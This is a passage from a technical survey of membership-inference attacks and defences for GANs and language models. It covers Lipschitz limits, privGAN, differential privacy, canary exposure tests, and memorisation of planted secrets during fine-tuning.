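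| Original, weight clipping | 0.113 | 0.501 | 3.11 | 0.053 | 0.502 | 2.08 |
| Original, spectral normalisation | 0.106 | 0.506 | 3.10 | 0.124 | 0.508 | 2.21 |
| Original, gradient penalty | failed | failed | failed | failed | failed | failed |
| Wasserstein, no limit | failed | failed | failed | failed | failed | failed |
| Wasserstein, weight clipping | 0.042 | 0.512 | 3.01 | 0.045 | 0.513 | 1.91 |
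| Wasserstein, spectral normalisation | 0.017 | 0.505 | 3.16 | 0.013 | 0.507 | 2.20 |
| Wasserstein, gradient penalty | 0.031 | 0.503 | 2.99 | 0.017 | 0.504 | 1.97 |

On faces, spectral normalisation cut the gap from 0.581 to 0.106 and the attack's AUC from 0.729 to 0.506, close to guessing, while the Inception score hardly changed. The tissue GAN leaked little even without a Lipschitz limit. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the tissue images, which reduces each image's effect on the model. They also tested an attacker who had no access to the discriminator but built an imitation of it from a known 30% of the training images and 30% of the unseen ones. Against the face GAN, this attacker's AUC fell from 0.549 without a limit to 0.497 with spectral normalisation.

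### Whether the smaller gap explains the smaller leak

The limits reduced the measured leakage, but it is less clear whether they did so by narrowing the gap. One of the paper's reviewers described the results as a correlation and the relationships as "not necessarily causal".

Most of the correlation comes from the difference between the GAN without a limit and the others. Among the five face GANs with a limit that trained successfully, the gap varies more than sixfold, from 0.017 to 0.113, but every AUC lies between 0.501 and 0.512. With about 6,600 members and as many non-members, chance alone can move an AUC by 0.01 either way, so their order could be due to chance. Part of the variation in the gap is also an artefact, because the original objective takes logarithms of the scores and the Wasserstein objective does not. Comparing only the tissue GANs trained with the original objective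 avoids this problem. In these GANs, spectral normalisation reduced the gap by only a tenth (from 0.138 to 0.124) but reduced the AUC's excess over 0.5 by about three-quarters.

The gap depends on the size of the scores, whereas the AUC depends only on their order. Suppose a Wasserstein discriminator scores every training photograph 9 and every unseen photograph 7. Dividing all its scores by 100 shrinks the gap from 2 to 0.02, but an attacker can still separate the two groups perfectly. Lipschitz limits can compress scores in this way. Since the AUC also fell, compression cannot fully explain these results, but a smaller gap alone would have been weak evidence of less memorisation.

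A simple threshold attack can also miss a leak. If every training image scores 0.5, half the unseen images score 0.2 and the other half 0.8, the average scores are equal and the threshold attack has an AUC of 0.5. Yet an attacker who looks for scores near 0.5 would always be right. In *Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack*, Shateri, Messina and colleagues (2023) therefore measure overfitting by how much the score distributions of training and unseen images overlap, not by the gap between their averages. They argue that a defence can reduce an attacker's success without reducing the gap. Their defence, which changes only the GAN's loss function, reduced attackers' success to about the level of guessing, with a small loss of image quality.

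The GANs compared on faces also differed in more than the Lipschitz limit. In the main text, Wu and colleagues give a learning rate of 0.0004 for the GAN without a limit and 0.0002 for the others. Their appendix lists 0.0004 for every GAN with the original objective, but a different momentum setting for spectral normalisation. Weight clipping reduced the AUC from 0.729 to 0.501. If the appendix is right, only the clipping differed between those two GANs, but if the main text is right, the lower learning rate may account for part of the improvement.

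Slower learning matters because discriminators overfit late in training. When Shateri and colleagues trained a GAN on handwritten digits, its discriminator scored training, unseen and generated images about the same after 100 passes through the data. It scored the training images high and everything else low only after several hundred passes. If an experiment stops every run at 400 passes, its results cannot show whether a Lipschitz limit prevents memorisation or only delays it.

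The theory is also inconclusive. Wu and colleagues infer, but do not prove, that Lipschitz limits make training stable in the learning-theory sense, and their theorem covers only the discriminator's loss. In *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples*, Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2022) call this notion of generalisation "not meaningful for GANs". A discriminator that outputs 0 for every image has no gap between its loss on training images and its loss on new ones, however bad the generator is.

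Lin and colleagues instead define generalisation by the distance between the generated and the real distribution, and ask whether a GAN that generalises well in this sense is private. Under certain assumptions, their upper bound on the advantage of an attacker who sees only generated samples shrinks as m^(−1/4), where m is the number of training examples, so sixteen times as much data halves the bound. Their differential privacy guarantee is much weaker. For n generated samples, δ is of the order of n/m, which is no better than publishing n random training records. In their analysis, good generalisation therefore protects the average record but gives no useful worst-case guarantee.

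The level Inception scores are weak evidence that the limits don't reduce quality. Wu and colleagues doubt that the score suits these datasets, because it relies on a classifier trained to recognise general objects, not faces or tissue. Accuracy on unseen data is easier to measure for classifiers, and Tan and colleagues found that strong regularisation clearly lowered it. In *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025), the strongest regularisation setting reduced the attack AUC on CIFAR-10 from 0.60 to 0.50, but test accuracy fell from 88% to 60%.

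### The same kind of attack on other GANs

*LOGAN* (Hayes, Melis and colleagues, 2017) introduced the attack on discriminator scores. Against a DCGAN trained on a tenth of the same face collection, the attack identified every training image after 250 passes. The paper also tested two regularisers as defences. Weight normalisation, which rescales each row of a weight matrix, barely helped. On the 500 people with the most photographs, it reduced the attack's improvement over guessing from 52% to 46%. Dropout reduced it to 23% but slowed training considerably. A different kind of GAN, BEGAN, leaked much less while producing good images, which *LOGAN* took as evidence that generalisation and privacy go together.

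Chen, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *GAN-Leaks*, come closer to a replication, although they did not set out to test Lipschitz limits. They trained several GANs on 20,000 celebrity photographs and attacked the discriminators. The AUC was 0.83 both for a plain DCGAN and for a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty. Wu and colleagues had found 0.503 for the latter. More training data usually means less leakage, so the larger dataset does not explain the difference, but the network design or the length of training might. On 8,192 intensive-care patients' records, the AUC for a GAN of this type was 0.98.

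Much larger GANs show a similar pattern. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018) introduced BigGAN, which used spectral normalisation and produced the best images of its time on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its discriminators classified more than 98% of training images as real, but only 50–55% of unseen real images, whatever regularisation the researchers tried. In a test with equal numbers of training and unseen images, an attacker who guessed "member" whenever the discriminator classified an image as real would be right about 72% to 74% of the time. That is similar to the AUC of 0.729 for the face GAN without any limit. Yet the generator did not appear to copy training images, because even those most similar to its samples were visibly different. A discriminator can therefore memorise its training set while the generator produces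 varied, realistic images.

Developers usually discard the discriminator after training, so attacks on it overstate the risk from releasing only a generator or its samples. The *GAN-Leaks* attack on samples alone had an AUC of just 0.51 against both the DCGAN and the GAN with a gradient penalty when they were trained on 20,000 celebrity photographs. Dataset size mattered far more than the type of GAN. The same attack reached 0.89 against the GAN with a gradient penalty when it was trained on 1,024 photographs.

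When the attacker had the generator itself, a stronger version of the attack reached about 0.65 against the GAN with the gradient penalty and 0.55 against the DCGAN. The GAN with the penalty leaked more but produced better images, with a distance of 24 from the real ones on a standard measure, compared with 35 for the DCGAN. Chen, Yu and colleagues suggest that the DCGAN resisted attack because it represented some of the data poorly.

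### Stability and mode collapse

Wu and colleagues found that training with the Wasserstein objective failed on both datasets without a Lipschitz limit, possibly because nothing bounded the discriminator's scores and its gradients exploded. With the original objective, the GAN without a limit trained successfully, while the one with a gradient penalty failed on both datasets. Weight normalisation also failed. A high learning rate may have caused the gradient-penalty failures. Miyato and colleagues had noticed that a high rate can destabilise training with this penalty, and according to Wu and colleagues' appendix, the failed runs used twice the rate of the Wasserstein runs that succeeded with it.

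BigGAN's training also collapsed eventually, despite spectral normalisation. A strong gradient penalty prevented the collapse but lowered the Inception score by 45%, and even the weakest penalty that prevented it lowered the score by 20%. Dropout and other regularisers involved a similar trade-off. Using weaker constraints and stopping before the collapse produced better images. On a dataset of 292 million images, about a hundred times the size of ImageNet, training remained stable without the extra penalties.

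A GAN can also fail by mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of output. *Bayesian GAN* (Saatchi and Wilson, 2017) avoided this by drawing many sets of network weights at random, in proportion to how plausible each set is given the data, and averaging over them. Saatchi and Wilson credit the improvement to exploring a wider range of possible generators. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the method works because it leaks less information about the training data. They interpret mode collapse as memorisation of a few training examples, and cite a proof that drawing one set of weights in this way can satisfy differential privacy.

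The conjecture remains weakly supported. The privacy result covers a single draw, and averaging over many draws adds to the privacy loss. Collapse and memorisation can also occur separately, since a generator might produce one blurred average face that matches nobody in the data, or reproduce every training image in turn without collapsing. A reviewer asked for measurements of how much a Bayesian GAN leaks, but the published paper contains none.

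*GAN-Leaks* offers mixed, indirect evidence from another model that aims to cover more of the data, a hybrid of a GAN and a variational autoencoder. An attacker with access to the generator did better against the hybrid (AUC 0.76) than against the DCGAN (0.55), but an attacker with access to the discriminator did worse against the hybrid (0.61) than against the DCGAN (0.83).

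## privGAN: a privacy defence built as a regulariser

Any privacy that a GAN gains from Lipschitz limits is a side effect, whereas *PrivGAN* (Mukherjee, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduces a regulariser designed for privacy. Microsoft, where the researchers worked, lists the research as *Protecting GANs against privacy attacks by preventing overfitting*, which reflects the optimistic view that the two goals align. The experiments test only half of this view, because they measure how far the regulariser reduces leakage and what drawbacks it has, but not whether it helps a GAN learn the population better.

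### How the penalty works

If a generator has learned only what is true of the whole population, nobody should be able to tell which random sample of that population it trained on. privGAN turns this idea into a training procedure:

1. Split the training data at random into N equal parts that do not overlap.
2. Train a separate generator and discriminator on each part.
3. Train one more network, the privacy discriminator, to guess which generator produced an image.
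4. Penalise each generator when the guess is right.

Suppose a photograph of Jane Smith is in part 1 and generator 1 begins to reproduce it. Generator 2 has trained on other photographs and is unlikely to produce the same image, so the image reveals which generator made it, and the penalty discourages generator 1 from producing it. Features that most faces share occur in both parts, so the generators are not penalised for reproducing them.

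The full objective is

min over the generators, max over all the discriminators: Σᵢ { E[log Dᵢ(x)] + E[log(1 − Dᵢ(Gᵢ(z)))] + λ E[log Pᵢ(Gᵢ(z))] }

The first two terms are the ordinary GAN objective for pair i, with x drawn from part i. Pᵢ is the probability that the privacy discriminator assigns to generator i, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. With two generators, a privacy discriminator that performs at chance gives Pᵢ = 0.5, and log 0.5 is −0.69. If it assigns generator 1's images to generator 1 with probability 0.99, the term rises to log 0.99, or −0.01. This raises the total by about 0.68λ compared with chance, and training adjusts the generators to make the total small.

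Mukherjee and colleagues proved that this penalty acts as a limit on how far the generators may differ. Write pᵢ for the distribution of the data in part i and gᵢ for the distribution of generator i's images. When every discriminator is as good as possible, the generators minimise

Σᵢ JSD(pᵢ, gᵢ) + (Nλ/2) × JSD(g₁, …, g_N)

apart from a constant. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much distributions differ. It is 0 when they are identical and log N when N distributions do not overlap at all. Let δ be the divergence between the generators at the solution. The same generators then also solve a second problem: fit each part of the data as closely as possible, as an ordinary GAN would, while keeping JSD(g₁, …, g_N) at or below δ. The proof is by contradiction. If other generators fitted the data better and stayed within the limit, they would also have a lower penalised total,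 so the original solution could not have been the best.

A larger λ means a smaller δ. With unlimited data, this limit would not make the generators worse, because every part of the data would have the same distribution and the best generators would already match. But δ is a result of training, and a developer cannot calculate it from λ in advance. It also does not bound the effect of a single record, so privGAN remains a heuristic defence.

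The limit also applies only to differences between generators. Two generators that both produce the same single face satisfy it perfectly, as do two that both reproduce Jane's face because each part of the data contains a photograph of her.

### What the attacks found

Mukherjee and colleagues tested privGAN with two generator–discriminator pairs on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), faces and CIFAR-10. They trained on a random tenth of each dataset for 500 passes and averaged the results of ten runs. Their main attacker has the discriminators and the whole dataset, and knows that training used a tenth of it. The attacker ranks every image by the highest score any discriminator gives it, and guesses that the top tenth were used in training. The attack's score is the share of those images that were in the training set, so random guessing scores 0.1.

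They also calculated an upper limit on the success of any attack that uses a discriminator's scores, not just attacks that look for high scores. This "oracle" measure compares the distribution of scores on training images with the distribution on unseen images. It is 0 when the distributions match and 1 when they do not overlap. In a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, an oracle score of t means that an attacker would be right at most (1 + t)/2 of the time.

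| Attack | Data | Ordinary GAN | privGAN, λ = 0.1 | privGAN, λ = 1 | privGAN, λ = 10 | DP GAN, ε = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores (guessing: 0.1) | Faces | 0.724 | 0.148 | 0.107 | 0.086 | 0.109 |
| Highest scores (guessing: 0.1) | CIFAR-10 | 0.723 | 0.568 | 0.424 | 0.154 | 0.107 |
| Oracle (no leak: 0) | Faces | 0.756 | 0.237 | 0.097 | 0.261 | 0.040 |
| Oracle (no leak: 0) | CIFAR-10 | 0.910 | 0.371 | 0.367 | 0.244 | 0.010 |
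| Generated images (guessing: 0.5) | Faces | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Generated images (guessing: 0.5) | CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

On faces, even the weakest penalty removed most of the leak that the main attack could detect, but CIFAR-10 needed a much stronger one. At λ = 10, the main attack on faces did slightly worse than guessing, but the oracle measure rose to 0.261, from 0.097 at λ = 1. An attacker who knew both score distributions would therefore be right 63% of the time instead of 55%. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that on some datasets too strong a penalty harms the quality or variety of the images and so weakens privacy.

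The oracle measure also makes privGAN look better than it is. As Mukherjee and colleagues describe it, the measure tests one discriminator at a time on the whole training set, although each trained on only half of it. A discriminator that perfectly separated its own half from all other images would score only 0.5. An attacker who combined both discriminators could therefore do better than the table suggests.

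In the last two rows, the attacker has only generated images, 100,000 of them. Given one set of training images and one set of unseen images, the attacker guesses that the training set is the one with more generated images close to it. privGAN reduced this attacker's success on all four datasets, but each figure rests on about 100 attacks, so chance can move it by 0.05. The fall from 0.77 to 0.55 on faces is clearly larger than chance would produce, but chance could explain the fall from 0.62 to 0.52 on CIFAR-10. Mukherjee and colleagues advise developers to release only generated images where they can, mixing the output of all the generators, and never to release the privacy discriminator, because an attacker could use it to infer membership.

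The DP GAN in the last column leaked much less than privGAN by the oracle measure. This protection against the attacks came from clipping and noise, not from a meaningful formal guarantee, since ε = 100 gives a bound of e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³.

### Penalising the generators or splitting the data

privGAN differs from an ordinary GAN in two ways: it has a penalty, and each of its networks trains on only part of the data. A comparison with an ordinary GAN cannot separate them. *Generative Models with Information-Theoretic Protection Against Membership Inference Attacks* supplied the missing control by training privGAN with λ = 0, which keeps the split and removes the penalty. The attack on discriminator scores was still about 31% less successful than against an ordinary GAN, on both Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

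This is probably because each network trained on half the data for the same number of passes, and so received half as many updates. The same study tested its own design, PIGAN, which applies a nearly identical penalty to a single generator trained on all the data. Without the penalty, PIGAN leaked about as much as an ordinary GAN.

Some of privGAN's protection is therefore similar to that of early stopping. In the original CIFAR-10 results, moving from an ordinary GAN to privGAN with λ = 0.1 reduced attack success by 21%. The control with no penalty achieved a larger reduction, though the two studies used different networks. The penalty must still have some effect, because attack success then fell from 0.568 to 0.154 as λ rose with the split unchanged. Results for larger numbers of pairs are harder to interpret. At λ = 1, going from two pairs to eight cut attack success on CIFAR-10 from 0.424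 to 0.101, but also left each discriminator with only about 750 images.

### The cost in quality and variety

To measure usefulness, Mukherjee and colleagues trained classifiers on generated images and tested them on real ones. Accuracy fell as λ rose. At λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, the drop was almost negligible for digits and clothing, and privGAN gave far higher accuracy than the DP GAN with ε = 100. But these GANs trained on the full training sets for 200 passes (400 for CIFAR-10), while the GANs attacked in the table trained on a tenth of the data for 500 passes. The claim that privGAN protects privacy with little loss of usefulness therefore relies on leakage measured in one set of models and usefulness measured in another.

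Mukherjee and colleagues call a direct comparison with the DP GAN unfair, because differential privacy protects against much more than membership inference. They still compared the two at equal attack success on digits and clothing, and privGAN was more useful over most of the range. The PIGAN study also found a modest advantage for privGAN at similar attack success. Classifiers trained on privGAN's images were right 79.6% of the time on clothing and 37.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 76.1% and 34.6% for a DP GAN. However, privGAN's CIFAR-10 images were somewhat worse than the DP GAN's on a standard measure of distance from real images (88 against 75, where lower is better).

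A stronger penalty also reduced variety. As λ rose, the generated digits became visibly worse and some appeared too often, an imbalance that matters for minority groups. The average entropy of a classifier's predictions fell, which by Mukherjee and colleagues' own definition means the digits became clearer, although they conclude that the digits became more ambiguous. If the generators became alike by producing only a few easy digits, their images would be both clearer and less varied.

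The published version, *privGAN* (2021), recommends starting with two pairs and λ = 1, and warns that adding pairs harms quality more than raising λ does. Shateri and colleagues consider both privGAN and PAR-GAN, a related design, unsuitable for small training sets.

### Does the penalty improve learning?

Mukherjee and colleagues write that their regulariser "could also lead to an improved learning of the data distribution", but leave this to future work. None of their results shows privGAN producing better images than an ordinary GAN. The study is evidence that regularisation reduces leakage, but not that a privacy defence improves performance on unseen data.

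A follow-up by Rajotte, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), *Reducing bias and increasing utility by federated generative modeling of medical images*, did find an improvement in a different setting, where each part of the data belongs to a different hospital. In one simulation with CIFAR-10 animal pictures, one site had too few of either deer or horses and the other had a balanced collection. Adding images from the first site's generator to its real data made a classifier more accurate, and the gain was largest when the imbalance was greatest. An ordinary GAN trained at that site gave no such benefit.

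The gain came from the other site's data. The penalty pushed the first generator to resemble the second, and so passed on information about animals that the first site lacked. When a single owner splits one dataset at random, neither part contains systematic information that the other lacks.

When the parts of the data have little in common, the penalty can remove real variety as well as memorised detail. In the same study, Rajotte and colleagues sorted images of one handwritten digit into two clusters by style and gave each site one cluster. The generators then produced only digits from the border between the two styles, because only those passed both discriminators.

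*PAR-GAN* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to testing generalisation. It also splits the data into separate parts and trains a discriminator on each, but it uses a single generator and no privacy discriminator. A copy of a training image might get a high score from the discriminator that memorised the image, but the others weren't trained on it, so the generator gains less from copying.

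According to Padariya and colleagues, PAR-GAN's evaluation measures the gap directly by comparing the full distributions of discriminator scores on training and held-out data. As the number of parts increased, the distributions became more alike and attacks less successful. This is a better test than comparing average scores, but it still measures the discriminators and not the quality of the generator's images. *MGMD-GAN* (Arefin, 2024) combines the two designs, using several generators and several discriminators on separate parts of the data.

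### Average leakage and the most exposed record

All the attack results for privGAN are averages over a dataset. At λ = 1, the main attack on faces scored 0.107, barely above guessing. It would score the same if the attacker identified about a dozen of the roughly 1,300 training faces with certainty and guessed about the rest.

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, argue that tests of heuristic defences generally have this fault. Their extreme example is a "defence" that only reveals whether one particular person is in the training set. With 50,000 records, an attacker's true-positive rate exceeds the false-positive rate by at most 0.002 percentage points, so the defence passes the usual tests.

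Even the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is an average over all members. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers to calculate the rate for each image separately. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 4% of members overall but identified the most vulnerable image 99.9% of the time. The most vulnerable images tended to have wrong labels or unusual content, such as a boat on land.

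Training thousands of models for every defence would cost too much, so Aerni and colleagues planted 500 canaries that imitate the most vulnerable images and measured leakage on those alone. They also adapted the attacks to each defence. Across five heuristic defences for classifiers, leakage was between 2 and more than 50 times as high as the ordinary evaluation suggested. They did not test privGAN, but three of the defences resemble it in some respect:

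- RelaxLoss reduces overfitting directly, by raising the training loss whenever it falls below a chosen level. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack still found a large share of mislabelled canaries, in a group of results that ran from about 30% to 70%.
- Data-free distillation trains the final classifier only on synthetic images. It was among the most private defences on average, but the attack found 72% of its canaries.
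- SELENA trains several models on different, partly overlapping portions of the data. A final model then learns from their predictions, using for each image only the models that did not train on it. The attack found 14% of mislabelled canaries, but 53% when a near-duplicate of each could also be in the training set.

SELENA's weakness is the most relevant to privGAN, because a near-duplicate in another part of the data would also prevent the privacy discriminator from detecting copying. SELENA's designers conjectured that mislabelled images with near-duplicates were unlikely in practice, but Aerni and colleagues found some in CIFAR-10.

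Defenders of heuristic methods reply that the worst case is too pessimistic, since real attackers do not choose the training data. Aerni and colleagues accept this, so they imitated vulnerable images that occur naturally instead of inventing the most damaging dataset possible. They argue that rejecting the extreme worst case does not justify looking only at the average.

They also object that researchers compare heuristic defences with weak versions of DP-SGD. They instead tuned DP-SGD for accuracy and ignored its formal guarantee, which was meaningless at ε above 10⁸. The resulting classifier was 91% accurate, and heuristic defences of similar accuracy leaked at least 5.5 times as much on the canaries. When they pushed DP-SGD to about 92% accuracy, it also failed to protect the most vulnerable images. The DP GAN at ε = 100 similarly had little measured leakage and no useful guarantee, but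 its images were much less useful than privGAN's.

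## A secret planted in a small language model

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced the canary test in *The Secret Sharer*, and their results remain the classic counterexample to the view that a model is private if it does not overfit. They used an LSTM, a kind of network common in language models before the transformers behind today's chatbots. The model had about 600,000 parameters and was trained to predict the next character in 5 MB of financial news. They added one sentence to the news, "My social security number is 078-05-1120", and stopped training when the loss on held-out text was lowest. When they typed the sentence as far as "078-", the model supplied the remaining digits.

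### Exposure

A model can make a secret much easier to guess without producing it. To measure this, Carlini and colleagues used canaries with a fixed beginning, such as "The random number is", followed by nine random digits. The digits are unrelated to financial news, so if the model assigns them a higher probability than other digits, the most likely reason is that it has memorised them.

After training, the researchers rank all the possible canaries by the probability that the model gives them, with the most probable at rank 1. The exposure of the planted canary is

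exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank

where |R| is the number of possibilities, here 10⁹. Each extra unit of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs when trying candidates in the model's order.

| Rank of the canary | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 500 million | 1 |
| 1 million | 10 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 |
| 1 | 29.9 |

In one run, the model gave the planted number, 281265017, the highest probability, about 15 times that of the runner-up, which differed by a single digit. But the most probable first digit was 0, not 2, so a casual user would probably not have found the secret by accident. A determined attacker would have found it by using a search program that follows the most probable beginnings first. One such program recovered a fully memorised secret in about 100,000 queries instead of a billion.

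Ranking a billion candidates is slow, so the researchers usually estimated exposure by fitting a curve to a sample. The estimate can exceed the true maximum of 29.9. In their tests, extraction always worked when the estimate was above 33 and never when it was below 31.

### When the model memorised the canary

Carlini and colleagues found that the model memorised the secret before it began to overfit. They trained on only 5% of the news so that overfitting would come quickly. Test loss fell until the tenth pass over the data and then rose. Exposure climbed during those ten passes, while the model was still improving on unseen text, and peaked at the tenth, so stopping at the lowest test loss would have selected the model with the highest exposure. Exposure did not grow during the later overtraining, and was slightly lower at pass 40 than at pass 10.

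The rise is stronger evidence than the plateau, because the canary was at rank 1 from pass 10 onwards. After that point, only the extrapolated part of the estimate could have shown further memorisation.

Newer models leak more when developers overtrain them. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned transformers, which means they trained existing models further on smaller, specialised datasets. Memorisation of sensitive details kept rising until the models had made about ten times as many passes through the data as they needed to reach the lowest validation loss. Early stopping therefore prevented much of the leak, but it helped least with rare secrets in otherwise predictable text.

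One of their experiments used a training set of 2,000 invented job applications. For 20 of these (1%), the correct answer was the applicant's "favourite number", four random digits that appeared nowhere in the application. When the models trained on those 20 examples alone, validation loss reached its minimum after one pass, because there was no pattern to learn. In the full set, the other 1,980 examples kept validation loss falling for about ten passes, and each pass gave the models another chance to memorise the 20 numbers. The models memorised these numbers far more strongly from the full set than from the 20 examples alone. Validation loss mostly reflects the majority of examples, so it is a poor guide to when a model has begun to memorise a few unusual records.

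### Why ordinary regularisers missed it

Carlini and colleagues tried three standard remedies:

- **Weight decay.** On the 5% sample it reduced overtraining and lowered the validation loss, but exposure did not change.
- **Dropout.** They trained ten models at each of several rates, from 0% to 90%. Dropout had no statistically significant effect on memorisation.
- **Quantisation.** They restricted each parameter to 256 possible values, which shrank the model from 2.4 MB to about 0.6 MB. The loss barely moved, from 1.18 to 1.19, and the canary was still extractable.

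Weight decay improved the model's performance on unseen text but did not protect the secret, so better generalization does not guarantee privacy.

The update rule for weight decay helps to explain the result:

θ ← θ − η(g + λθ)

Here g is the average gradient of the batch and λ is the strength of the penalty. λθ depends on how large the parameters are, regardless of which example made them large. A λ strong enough to stop the model storing the canary would also shrink the parameters that encode spelling and grammar. The canary is hard to suppress because a surprising example has a large gradient, and hardly any other text has a gradient that opposes it, since nothing else in the financial news indicates which digits should follow "The random number is".

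Dropout and quantisation also don't distinguish the secret from anything else the model learns. Even the quantised model had 4.8 million bits of storage, far more than the 30 bits needed to store nine digits.

DP-SGD limits the size of each example's gradient before averaging. Suppose the limit is 1, a canary appears once per pass for 100 passes, and each pass has 1,000 steps. The canary can then contribute at most 100 to the summed updates, however surprising it is. DP-SGD also adds noise with standard deviation σ at each of the 100,000 steps, which accumulates in any one direction to about σ × √100,000, or 316σ. With σ = 1, the noise is about three times the canary's largest possible contribution. A pattern found in every sentence contributes at every step, so with 100 sentences in a batch its total can reach 10 million, and the noise hardly affects it.

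### What differential privacy did

Carlini and colleagues then trained the same LSTM with DP, using a modified optimiser, for 100 passes.

| Training | ε | Test loss | Estimated exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| With DP | 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |
| With DP | 1.21 | 1.59 | 2.3 |
| With DP | 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| With DP | 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| With DP | 2 × 10⁸ | 1.32 | 3.2 |
| With DP | 10⁹ | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| Without DP | none | 1.17 | 31.0 |

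DP prevented extraction in every case without improving generalisation. It raised the test loss, and more so as ε fell. The differences in exposure among the DP models mean little, because a canary that left no trace would still score 2.8 or more about one time in seven. All six scores are above 1, the median for a canary the model has never seen, so a faint trace may remain.

For the smaller values of ε, theory predicts this protection. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, worked out when DP prevents an attacker from recovering a secret, given how hard the secret is to guess in the first place. For nine random digits and m guesses, their bound is approximately

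chance of success ≤ e^ε × m / 10⁹

plus a negligible allowance for δ. At ε = 5.26, one guess succeeds at most twice in ten million attempts, although the same ε gives almost no protection against membership inference. A million guesses could succeed up to 19% of the time. Once ε passes about 21, the bound places no useful limit on even a single guess. For a four-digit PIN this happens at about 9.

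The guarantees at ε = 89 and above are therefore meaningless for this canary, yet its exposure stayed low for two reasons. First, ε bounds the privacy loss for the worst possible data and, in the standard analysis, against an attacker who sees every update during training, whereas the canary test uses only the finished model. Second, clipping still limits the canary's influence when the noise is tiny. Carlini and colleagues did not measure how much each contributed to the protection.

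Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, made that comparison on a billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a Google language model. They fine-tuned it on company emails containing 3,000 canaries, each of which appeared once. After the same number of training steps, adding noise of only 0.4% of the clipping limit made the canaries considerably harder to detect than clipping alone did. But the model trained with noise had not yet reached the same held-out loss, so some of the difference may be due to slower learning.

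When they trained the model for longer, until its loss matched that of a model without DP, canaries that a language model had written with its randomness turned up revealed a worrying leak. Older kinds of canary, such as random words or invented personal details, did not, so an auditor who used only those would have judged this noise level safe.

### From one canary to other secrets

The 2018 experiments on timing, regularisers and differential privacy used a tiny model and one artificial secret. Carlini and colleagues also looked for real secrets in the emails of employees at Enron, an energy company whose correspondence became public during a federal investigation. They trained a separate model on the emails of each of several employees, and extracted three of the ten credit card and social security numbers they tested.

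Memorisation was much weaker when the training set was large. In Smart Compose, Google's system for completing sentences in emails, a canary that appeared once among a billion sequences was not measurably memorised, and one inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10. Results from *Hubble* (2025), a set of language models with controlled insertions in their training data, also support diluting sensitive text in a larger dataset, though this may not remove the risk completely.

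Fine-tuning datasets are usually much smaller, and the original result holds there for far larger models. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which has over 30,000 times as many parameters as the LSTM, to classify customers' questions to a bank. Accuracy on unseen questions rose from 56% to more than 91%, while the model memorised four-digit codes planted in the data. After each code had appeared 16 times, the median exposure reached 13.3, the maximum for four digits.

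Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that exposure depends heavily on how the auditor sets up the test:

- When the code was visible in the customer's question as well as in the answer, the model learned to copy it instead of memorising it. Median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances.
- Codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 when every canary appeared equally often, but 13.3 when the data also contained canaries repeated more often.
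- With a constant learning rate, codes that appeared eight times late in training had a median exposure of 13.3, compared with 3.7 for early ones. With a learning rate that shrank over time, the late codes scored only 1.3.

A canary can prove that a model memorises secrets, but its score does not estimate the risk to every record in the data.

### The same defences on a larger model

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues repeated the comparison of defences on a billion-parameter transformer. They fine-tuned it on 20 medical cases, each with an invented patient identifier, then asked it for the diagnosis given only the identifier. Their leakage score uses the most successful of four attacks and rescales its AUC so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Without a defence, the held-out loss was 2.28.

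| Defence | Held-out loss | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 2.28 | 0.90 |
| Ordinary gradient clipping | 2.29 | 0.88 |
| Dropout (10%) | 2.07 | 0.84 |
| DP, ε = 16 | 3.93 | 0.18 |
| DP, ε = 8 | 4.57 | 0.09 |
| Reference penalty, w = 1, third round | 2.21 | 0.59 |
| Reference penalty, w = 2 | 2.64 | 0.38 |

Dropout improved the predictions on unseen cases, but the model still leaked most of its training diagnoses. DP reduced leakage to about the level of chance, but also removed most of what the model had gained from fine-tuning. With only 20 patients, a score of 0.26 can occur by chance, so the scores can't be used to rank the two DP models.

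The last two rows use a regulariser that the researchers designed for memorised details. They split the data in half, train a reference model on one half, and train the final model on the other with the loss

−log p + w × max(0, log p − log p_ref)

for each token (a word or part of a word), where p is the probability that the final model gives it and p_ref is the reference model's. Both models can learn a pattern that occurs in both halves, so learning it costs little. A diagnosis that only one half contains makes p rise above p_ref. At w = 1 the two terms then cancel and the model gains nothing by memorising the diagnosis further, while at w = 2 training pushes the probability back down. In later rounds, the previous round's defended model serves as the reference.

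In the third round at w = 1, this penalty gave a lower held-out loss than undefended training and less leakage than any ordinary regulariser in the table. It did better still on the job applications with 20 hidden numbers, in a model of 160 million parameters. There the researchers combined it with LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters. LoRA alone, at its largest setting, had a leakage score of 0.51. Adding the penalty cut this to 0.14, close to the score of an untrained model, and the held-out loss was no higher than without any defence. DP reached similar leakage only by raising the loss at least fourfold. At a looser DP setting, ε = 256, the model leaked about as much as with LoRA alone.

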